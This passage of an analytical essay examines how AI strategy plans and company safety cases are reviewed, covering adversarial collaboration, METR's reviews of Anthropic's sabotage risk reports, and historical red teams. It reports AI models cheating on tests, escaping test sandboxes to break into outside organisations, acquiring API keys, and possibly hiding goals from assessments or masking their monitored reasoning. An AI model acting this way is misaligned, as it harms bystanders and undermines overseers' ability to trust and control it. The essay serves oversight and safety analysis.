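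Many critics also rejected the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee described "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like himself, who don't. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, doubted that Plan A would work, because he thinks making superintelligence safe is too hard, but he hoped that attempting it might persuade leaders to halt development. Some people call the plan too fast and others call it too slow. Zvi takes this as a sign that the plan is doing something right, but it shows only that the critics disagree, since one side may be correct.

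Most of the critics who got answers to their detailed objections came from a small circle. Davidson, Ngo and the critic who complained about credit had all commented on the plan before publication. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI. Staff of Lightcone, which runs the forum, had worked on the plan for months. The authors praised Davidson, Ngo and 1a3orn for constructive criticism and were much harsher with Krier, who disputed more of their assumptions. Krier's employer would lose money under the plan, so he isn't a neutral reviewer either.

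This circle of critics was good at finding problems with AI races and computing power. It was less able to judge whether Chinese leaders would accept the deal, whether Canadian voters would tolerate Chinese data centres, or whether inspectors could detect cheating within a day. Davidson says he is no expert on verification. An open invitation doesn't bring in people who have never heard of the plan or have no reason to spend a week reading it, so the authors would probably have to recruit and pay them.

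Open review also didn't settle the disagreement over how fast AI will advance, which underlies many of the others. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that the plan's supporters and detractors have incompatible expectations about this, and said he didn't know which to believe. He suggested that the two sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already passed many supposed warning signs without stopping.

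## What happens when people who disagree about AI strategy investigate it together?

Buterin's proposal to agree on warning signs in advance resembles adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to identify what evidence would settle their dispute.

When researchers had people who disagreed about AI risk investigate it together, the two sides came to understand each other fairly well but hardly changed their minds. The exercise did help locate their disagreement, most of which concerned events after 2030. Nobody appears to have used the method on a complete AI transition plan.

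### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration in the early 2000s as an alternative to the usual academic exchange of critiques and replies, in which neither side gives way. Under his rules, the opponents first agree on exactly what they dispute and design a study for which their views predict different results. Before seeing the results, each side states which findings would change its mind. A neutral arbiter records these statements, so that nobody can reinterpret them later, and keeps the data. Everyone then publishes the results together, along with any remaining disagreement.

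Kahneman later used the method on a dispute of his own. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a smartphone app to ask people how they felt at various moments, reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people and kept rising for everyone else. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because the yes-or-no questions in the older survey couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

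Both sides could accept the same data as relevant, and the data already existed. People arguing about superintelligence have neither advantage.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

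| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and two domain experts | Eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI |
| How FRI found them | Its 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% | Recommendations from staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and a wider search for people likely to put the risk above 10% |
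| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and held video calls that paired one person from each group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the resulting questions and spent about an hour on each of four.

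The discussions account for only part of the small shift in the concerned group's median. Six of the group's members lowered their forecasts, but three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's main arguments much as the other group did. For example, the concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard and require many separate things to go wrong. But FRI's researchers judged the match themselves, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

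### Scoring a question

FRI scored each question by how much its answer would be likely to reduce the disagreement between two people. In its example of a nearly perfect question, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they should agree almost completely about the risk.

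No real question came close. The best one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the forecasts of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases). Their score as a pair on this question was the median among all 121 possible pairs.

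| | Blake's risk forecast | Yael's risk forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thinks a yes is 15% likely and Yael thinks it is 31.5% likely. FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 22.2%. Their expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, about one point less than now. FRI scored the question on a logarithmic scale, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into about 1.2 points.

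Even this small reduction depends on how FRI combines the forecasts. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because people who already know how they would respond to each answer can't expect to change their minds on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The question would bring them closer on average only if Yael overestimates the chance of a yes. If the answer is yes, they will end up further apart in percentage points than they started.

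Some questions would probably widen the gap between the groups. The one that would widen it most was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Concerned participants would be much reassured if this happened and somewhat more worried if it didn't, but most sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts either way. The most informative question for the sceptics was also about people like themselves. It was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

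### Waiting for 2030

FRI doesn't appear to have published answers to its near-term questions yet. Most stay open until 2030, and although an event could settle one as "yes" before then, a "no" usually can't be confirmed until the question closes.

At least one question may already be hard to judge: whether, after an AI system that cost at least $10 million seeks power, developers will try to disable or destroy it. The sceptics thought this 5% likely and the concerned group 30%. FRI's list of power-seeking behaviour includes an AI hacking on its own initiative, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might count. But somebody would have to decide whether the agents had acted on their own initiative and whether stopping them amounted to disabling the system.

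People might also be wrong about how clear answers would change their minds. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe, if two AI disasters of increasing size happened, was 37% after they considered the question for ten minutes but 17% after an hour. Many expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered them within weeks because policymakers were giving AI more attention. Such forecasts are best treated as rough guesses when setting a plan's triggers.

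The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. That difference in timing matters a great deal to someone choosing between an immediate halt and a gradual programme of safeguards.

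People can agree that an event is important but disagree about what it would show. The participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. Buterin's proposed trigger of 25% unemployment could easily divide people in the same way.

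### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

A less formal collaboration began with a two-day workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, couldn't find any.

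The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which authors from both sides revised until it represented their views. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and lists eleven points of agreement. Many of them concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would be far from normal if it arrived within a decade. They expected it no earlier than 2029. They also thought AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029.

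Their main disagreements concern what happens after that.

| Disputed point | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI will arrive | Not soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world | Probably within a decade, with three authors' median dates at 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What happens if AI automates AI research | Other bottlenecks limit progress | Progress accelerates dramatically |
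| What high test scores show | Little about whether AI can do the job | Some tests are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research |
| Whether people can control AI without solving alignment | Other controls will help to manage AI's effects | Those controls will probably fail once AI is far more capable than people |

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

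Despite these differences, both sides support research on alignment and on ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They think governments should employ more people who understand AI and watch for companies that secretly use AI to rapidly improve AI. Both oppose letting current systems control critical infrastructure, weapons or government decisions.

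The statement follows only some of Kahneman's rules. Carlini brought the authors together and they published jointly, but they didn't say in advance what would change their minds, and they had no new data to examine. Their agreement about the next few years also makes the dispute harder to settle, since events both sides expect can't show which is right. The authors said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

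### Testing premises rather than plans

Adversarial collaboration works better for testing an assumption that a plan depends on than for testing the whole plan, because opponents need a claim specific enough for evidence to count against it. For example, MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about using more powerful AI for alignment research. They could test this disagreement with an experiment on the next generation of models, and state beforehand which results would change their minds.

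A plan also depends on several assumptions being true together. FRI asked participants how each event alone would change their forecasts, so its results don't show how several events together would change them. Suppose Friedman and the Plan A team agreed to watch whether China admits foreign inspectors to a civilian data centre by 2028. If it did, Friedman might change his mind about China's willingness to cooperate, but he could still doubt that Congress would support the deal or that the US would share its algorithms. They would need to investigate each of these doubts, then judge whether the answers together were good enough.

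Agreeing on the premises wouldn't necessarily settle which plan to choose. One FRI sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People can also agree about the risk but disagree about how much freedom or economic growth to give up to reduce it.

FRI came closest to examining a plan when it asked participants about a published list of twelve ideas for US AI policy. Every concerned participant who answered said they would be less worried if the government were carrying out at least four of them by 2030, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. But participants were mostly judging what adopting these policies would reveal about the world, not whether the policies would work. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want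 to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, but their proposal comes from one team, not from opponents investigating together.

### Polite participants and the middle ground

People who investigate a disagreement together don't necessarily compromise. FRI looked for collaborative participants, and its moderators stepped in a few times when discussions became combative, but the groups' median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 160 at the end. Kahneman and Killingsworth found that each had been right about different people, rather than settling on a position between their two views.

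The objection applies better to the joint statement, whose authors set out to list what they agreed on. None of its eleven points calls for slowing AI down or for a deal with China, the two central ideas of Plan A. A legislator could easily mistake the list for a complete programme, when it covers only what neither side disputes. The authors say plainly that they still disagree "wildly" about the long term.

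A more serious problem with choosing participants is that the people who would have to carry out a plan get left out. FRI recruited forecasters and researchers, not officials and executives, and its funder recommended many of the people on one side. Organisers examining a treaty would need diplomats, inspectors and people from the countries that are supposed to sign it.

Joint investigations may also need some participants who are harder to get along with. In Séb Krier's dispute with Plan A's authors, an arbiter could have asked each side to restate the other's position until the other agreed that the restatement was accurate. That would at least have separated misrepresentations from real disagreements.

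## How do outsiders review AI companies' own safety plans?

Critics of Plan A could read the whole plan, but much of the evidence behind an AI company's safety plan is confidential. Outsiders can examine it only if the company lets them, and the company usually chooses the reviewers.

Reviewers have found mistakes in Anthropic's account of its own risks, and the company has corrected several. But they have focused much more on whether the evidence supports Anthropic's estimate of present risk than on whether its plan for more powerful models would work. They also did not foresee how AI agents would break into other organisations' systems in 2026.

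### A safety framework as a plan

A company's safety framework has the parts of a plan. Its goal is to avoid a catastrophe, its triggers are mostly test results, and its steps are safeguards. The company may also publish a risk report on how dangerous it thinks its current models are.

Before a structured review starts, the company and the reviewer have to agree on which models and dangers it covers, which confidential documents the reviewer sees, and which staff the reviewer may question. The reviewer should have no financial stake in the result. The reviewer should also give a written verdict on each main claim, so that readers can tell which objections threaten the plan's conclusion. Finally, the reviewer needs the right to publish the review, because otherwise the company could suppress an unfavorable one.

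### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The fullest published examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work.

The most useful finding came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm because METR's own verdict would depend on them. One was that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, which matters because people monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report in response. Anthropic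 could check this finding against its training records, which is unusual in a review of a plan.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a review in parallel with METR's. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both reviews endorsed their estimate of the risk but questioned some of the evidence. They add that the exercise supported changes to training that should make models' reasoning easier to monitor. An internal team can access evidence more easily than an outsider, but its members work for the company. The two reviews also weren't fully independent of each other, because METR had read a draft of the internal one.

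METR has since reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk assessments.

| Review | What METR saw | Verdict | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, the internal review, sample test data and checklist answers | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic's estimates of training compute, and staff's views beyond one interview |
| METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The full report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | Whether the model behaved better because it recognised tests |
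| METR (2026), May: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The relevant section of the risk report and some confidential material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate | How far to trust a small staff survey |

The single interview in 2025 was a serious limitation. METR had wanted to question employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, and the company asked for volunteers, but METR had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched the answers, though one interview can't rule out a misleading answer about work the employee knew little about.

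### Attacking a safety case step by step

The argument in a safety case normally has one main conclusion, several supporting claims, and evidence for each claim. Bowman and colleagues call their document a risk report instead, because they describe the existing risk without arguing that it falls below a level set in advance. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* nevertheless describes it as the first time a developer has produced something like a safety case for a model. Reviewers can break down both kinds of document in the same way.

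The Opus 4.6 report is a good example. Its conclusion rests on four claims, which METR judged separately.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | The model sometimes cheats and deceives, which suggests that training doesn't fully work |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agreed | Minor issues only |
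| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | It may recognise artificial tests |
| Limited abilities and monitoring would make ambitious harm very difficult | Agreed | Little evidence sets an upper limit on the model's abilities |

A reviewer first checks how the plan's claims depend on one another. For example, finding no dangerous goals in a model is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR accepted that Anthropic had found none, but was unsure whether the model could hide them, so the result was less reassuring.

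As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, and the assessment would expose them 80% of the time and never flags a harmless model. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance drops to about 1% (0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95)). If the model often recognises tests, so that the assessment would expose dangerous goals only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

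The reviewer then asks which other parts of the argument use the same doubtful claim. Anthropic had described eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR found that the case against three of them relied on the same assessment, so a weakness in that assessment affected all three.

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey in which none of 16 staff thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Even without pressure, METR didn't think such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

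METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It did much the same in May, when it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. That reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but it can't help a company decide whether to release the next one, because a reviewer would have only the weaker argument before release.

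Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which changes followed the criticism.

### What Anthropic's new policy requires

These reviews were partly practice for rules that Anthropic introduced when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report has to explain the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

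Anthropic must get outside review in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress, so the second requirement takes effect very late. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, and METR's reviews support this, but until a model reaches that level the company can stop unless the trust objects.

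Reviewers' rights during a review are stronger than their right to be called in for one. The trust approves each reviewer, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see almost everything and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the company can wait to send them the report until the chief executive and another senior officer have approved it, and up to a week after giving it to the board and the trust. A critical review could therefore arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform.

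The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's central promise, which was to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. The company now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself separately from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the technology advances.

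The lead developer of Anthropic's new policy defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and welcomes the move towards outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but adds that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

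### Following a plan and having a good one

A compliance auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while a strategic red team examines whether keeping them would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside compliance audit about once a year and explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes" from it.

The lapses that Anthropic (2026) lists from its first year under the policy show the difference. The company finished one set of evaluations three days late, which broke a rule but probably did not affect safety. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. This could matter much more, because the company might wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal.

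The rewritten promise is an even clearer example. A compliance auditor could find Anthropic fully compliant with both the old policy and the new one, even though Anthropic promises less in the new one. Only someone reviewing the policy itself would ask whether the remaining promise is enough.

METR's reviews fall between these two kinds of check. METR went well beyond checking compliance by challenging Anthropic's reasoning and recommending new safeguards. But it assessed whether particular models were dangerous in 2025 and early 2026. It didn't examine whether competition would force Anthropic to release a dangerous model later, the larger weakness Anthropic itself had identified in its plan.

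### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered real organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, and that METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents.

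Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

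Earlier reviewers had noticed some of the warning signs. In March, METR reported that Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat on tests more than its predecessor, though METR stressed that the comparison wasn't rigorous. Opus 4.6 cheated in over 10% of attempts at one set of long programming tasks. It was also overeager when using computers and tended to acquire API keys, the credentials that let a program use an online service. METR suspected that other misbehaviour remained undetected. It advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool instead of 10%, and to red-team its monitoring.

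METR did not warn that an agent might escape through a badly sealed test and attack another organisation. The report it was reviewing dealt with sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe, and none of the report's eight pathways described an agent breaking into a bystander's computers for the sake of a test. METR also accepted Anthropic's reasoning about the pathway in which a model escapes and operates on its own. It identified the tendency to cheat but missed how cheating would hurt outsiders. METR deserves only partial credit, because a review that raises dozens of concerns is likely to include one that resembles whatever happens next.

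The comparison is also imperfect. METR's three reviews didn't cover OpenAI, and Anthropic's incidents involved models newer than Opus 4.6, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Before the incidents, Mengesha (2026) criticized the frameworks themselves, arguing in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies plan to prevent harm but hardly plan how to respond together when prevention fails. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A shared response plan might have shortened that four-day delay, though it couldn't have stopped the attack.

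Mengesha proposes a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned response to each, including what would trigger it. The registry's staff could then look for gaps in these plans before an emergency. For example, they might find that a company expects a cloud provider to shut down runaway agents, while the provider is waiting for the company's instructions.

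### What companies and governments now promise

The incidents made outside review a political issue. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

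Anthropic has moved furthest on access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

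METR's right to publish has also improved. In March, Anthropic could veto METR's entire review, though it used its powers only to have one minor point reworded. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly, but it can't veto findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, still needs permission to publish.

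OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't get employee-level access.

Documents are of limited use to outside reviewers if staff are afraid to explain them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, so METR's proposal that companies allow private staff interviews seems sensible.

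Independence is harder to secure than access, since the companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. If the law required audits, they would not depend on a company's willingness to be audited, but somebody would still have to decide who pays and what the audit covers. It would be easier to legally require audits of a company's compliance with its policy than of the policy's quality, because an auditor can compare the company's conduct with the written policy but has no similar standard for judging whether the policy is good enough.

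### Strategic red-teaming for company boards

A company's board could commission that missing review itself. Janssen proposes that the board's audit committee, or an equivalent independent body, should hire a red team to examine a major AI strategy before approving it. His process has six parts, which test:

- whether the AI serves the organisation's mission
- which assumptions the strategy makes
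- what happens if a supplier fails
- whether the finances survive bad outcomes
- whether the organisation can meet its legal duties
- who can explain, override or repair the system's decisions

The rules about independence would be the most useful part for an AI developer. The executives who own the strategy couldn't narrow the red team's scope. They could correct factual errors but couldn't soften the findings, and they would reply in a separate document. If they refused access to something, the refusal would count as a finding. The red team would report directly to the committee and couldn't have a financial interest in the strategy going ahead. The board would then record which assumptions remained unsupported, what it decided, and what would make it reconsider.

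Under this arrangement, the board would see the criticism before making its decision, which Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee. But the board of a company that develops AI, rather than just adopting it, would also need to ask how competitors and governments would respond to its plan, and it might not want to hear the answer if it shares the executives' commercial interests.

This design has no results yet. Janssen suggests testing it by having boards consider a strategy with and without the red team's findings, checking whether different reviewers give the same assumption the same grade, and running a pilot on a real decision. He also suggests applying it to past failures to see whether it would have exposed the faulty assumption in time. The 2026 break-ins would be an obvious case, provided the reviewers worked only from documents written before the break-ins and didn't know which assumption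 had failed.

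## Why have past red teams of strategy failed?

Historians can judge past red teams by what happened afterwards, which nobody can yet do for reviewers of AI plans. Three well-documented cases went wrong for different reasons. In 1976, the sponsors of Team B helped choose members who already shared their view. In 2002, the organisers of a US military exercise restricted the red commander after he did too well. In September 2023, an Israeli officer whose job was to challenge intelligence assessments warned his superiors about Hamas four times without changing their minds.

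People tend to remember red teams that ended in scandal or disaster, so these cases can't show how often red teams fail.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had been adding nuclear weapons for a decade. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought US intelligence was underestimating the build-up. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. Outsiders would study the same secret data as the agencies and see whether it could support different conclusions. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put the board off. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the proposal.

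Military Wiki's *Team B* counts 16 outside experts on three panels. One panel examined the Soviet Union's low-altitude air defences, another the accuracy of its missiles, and the third its objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the third panel, which is the one most people mean by "Team B". The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham attended, and that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who later joined.

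Members of the advisory board helped choose the panels. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, a former arms-control official, who wrote that everyone on the Pipes panel had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The researcher Anne Cahn added that the panel's main conclusions had already appeared in public many times.

The panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of explaining Soviet weapons through American ideas, especially mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Somebody leaked the dispute to the press before the end of the year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence denied a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", but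 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1978 that the panel's views had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year.

Later evidence contradicts some of the panel's specific claims. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. A claim becomes almost impossible to refute when analysts treat missing evidence as a possible sign of success.

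Team B's defenders rely less on its numbers than on its criticism of the official estimates. Senator Malcolm Wallop pointed out that those estimates first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the American number of missiles, then that they were unlikely to exceed it substantially, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the panel's criticism of how the agencies worked, such as their habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and argues that some of these faults persist. Lawrence Korb, in the Los Angeles Times' *It’s Time to Bench ‘Team B’*, argues instead that hard-liners created Team B because they would not accept the balanced judgement of professionals.

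The defenders are probably right that the agencies needed a challenge. But showing that an estimate was too low doesn't establish how much higher it should be, and the Backfire forecast was more than twice the true figure. The dispute about intentions is harder to settle. Soviet military writing described nuclear war as winnable, but former Soviet officers told American interviewers in the early 1990s that their commanders had understood how devastating such a war would be and wanted to avoid it.

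Senators also disagreed about what had gone wrong. The committee found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, and Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Moynihan replied that if the aim was to learn why earlier estimates had been misleading, it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with them. Moynihan's argument would justify using a one-sided panel to find objections, but not treating its conclusion as an independent second opinion, because anyone who knew the members could have predicted that conclusion.

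### The panels that did better

Of the red teams in this history, the two technical panels came closest to succeeding. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take between them and the agencies' analysts, and judged that the panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. On Soviet objectives, it found little give-and-take on the broader issues, and said the agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate opponents.

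All three panels had the same sponsor and ground rules and worked in the same year, so dependence on the sponsor can't by itself explain why one of them went badly. The subject probably mattered a great deal. Two engineers who disagree about a missile's accuracy can go through the test data together, but Pipes and the CIA couldn't have measured what Soviet leaders wanted.

The committee judged how the panels worked and chose not to decide whose estimates were correct. Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true. His objection has some force here, since Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet records, later argued that US intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in this period. The accuracy panel may therefore have had a good exchange with the agencies without bringing them closer to the truth.

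### Millennium Challenge 2002

In summer 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a very large exercise, combining computer simulation with live forces, to test three new concepts. One was effects-based operations, in which commanders choose attacks for their effect on the enemy's whole system rather than for the targets destroyed. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red side.

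Van Riper expected to lose a conventional fight against better technology, so he fought as an insurgent would. According to OODA Loop, he decided early in the game to strike a fleet of 16 American ships before it could attack him. The simulated losses were so heavy that the organisers restored the fleet and started again. Van Riper later complained that they then told his forces not to shoot down approaching aircraft, forbade some weapons and ordered him to reveal where some of his units were.

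He put his objections in writing while the exercise was still fresh, in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (12 August 2002). He took from the exercise's planning documents the criteria by which the organisers had promised to judge the concepts, and commented on how limits on the red side could affect each one. This was a good way to complain because it held the organisers to their own standard.

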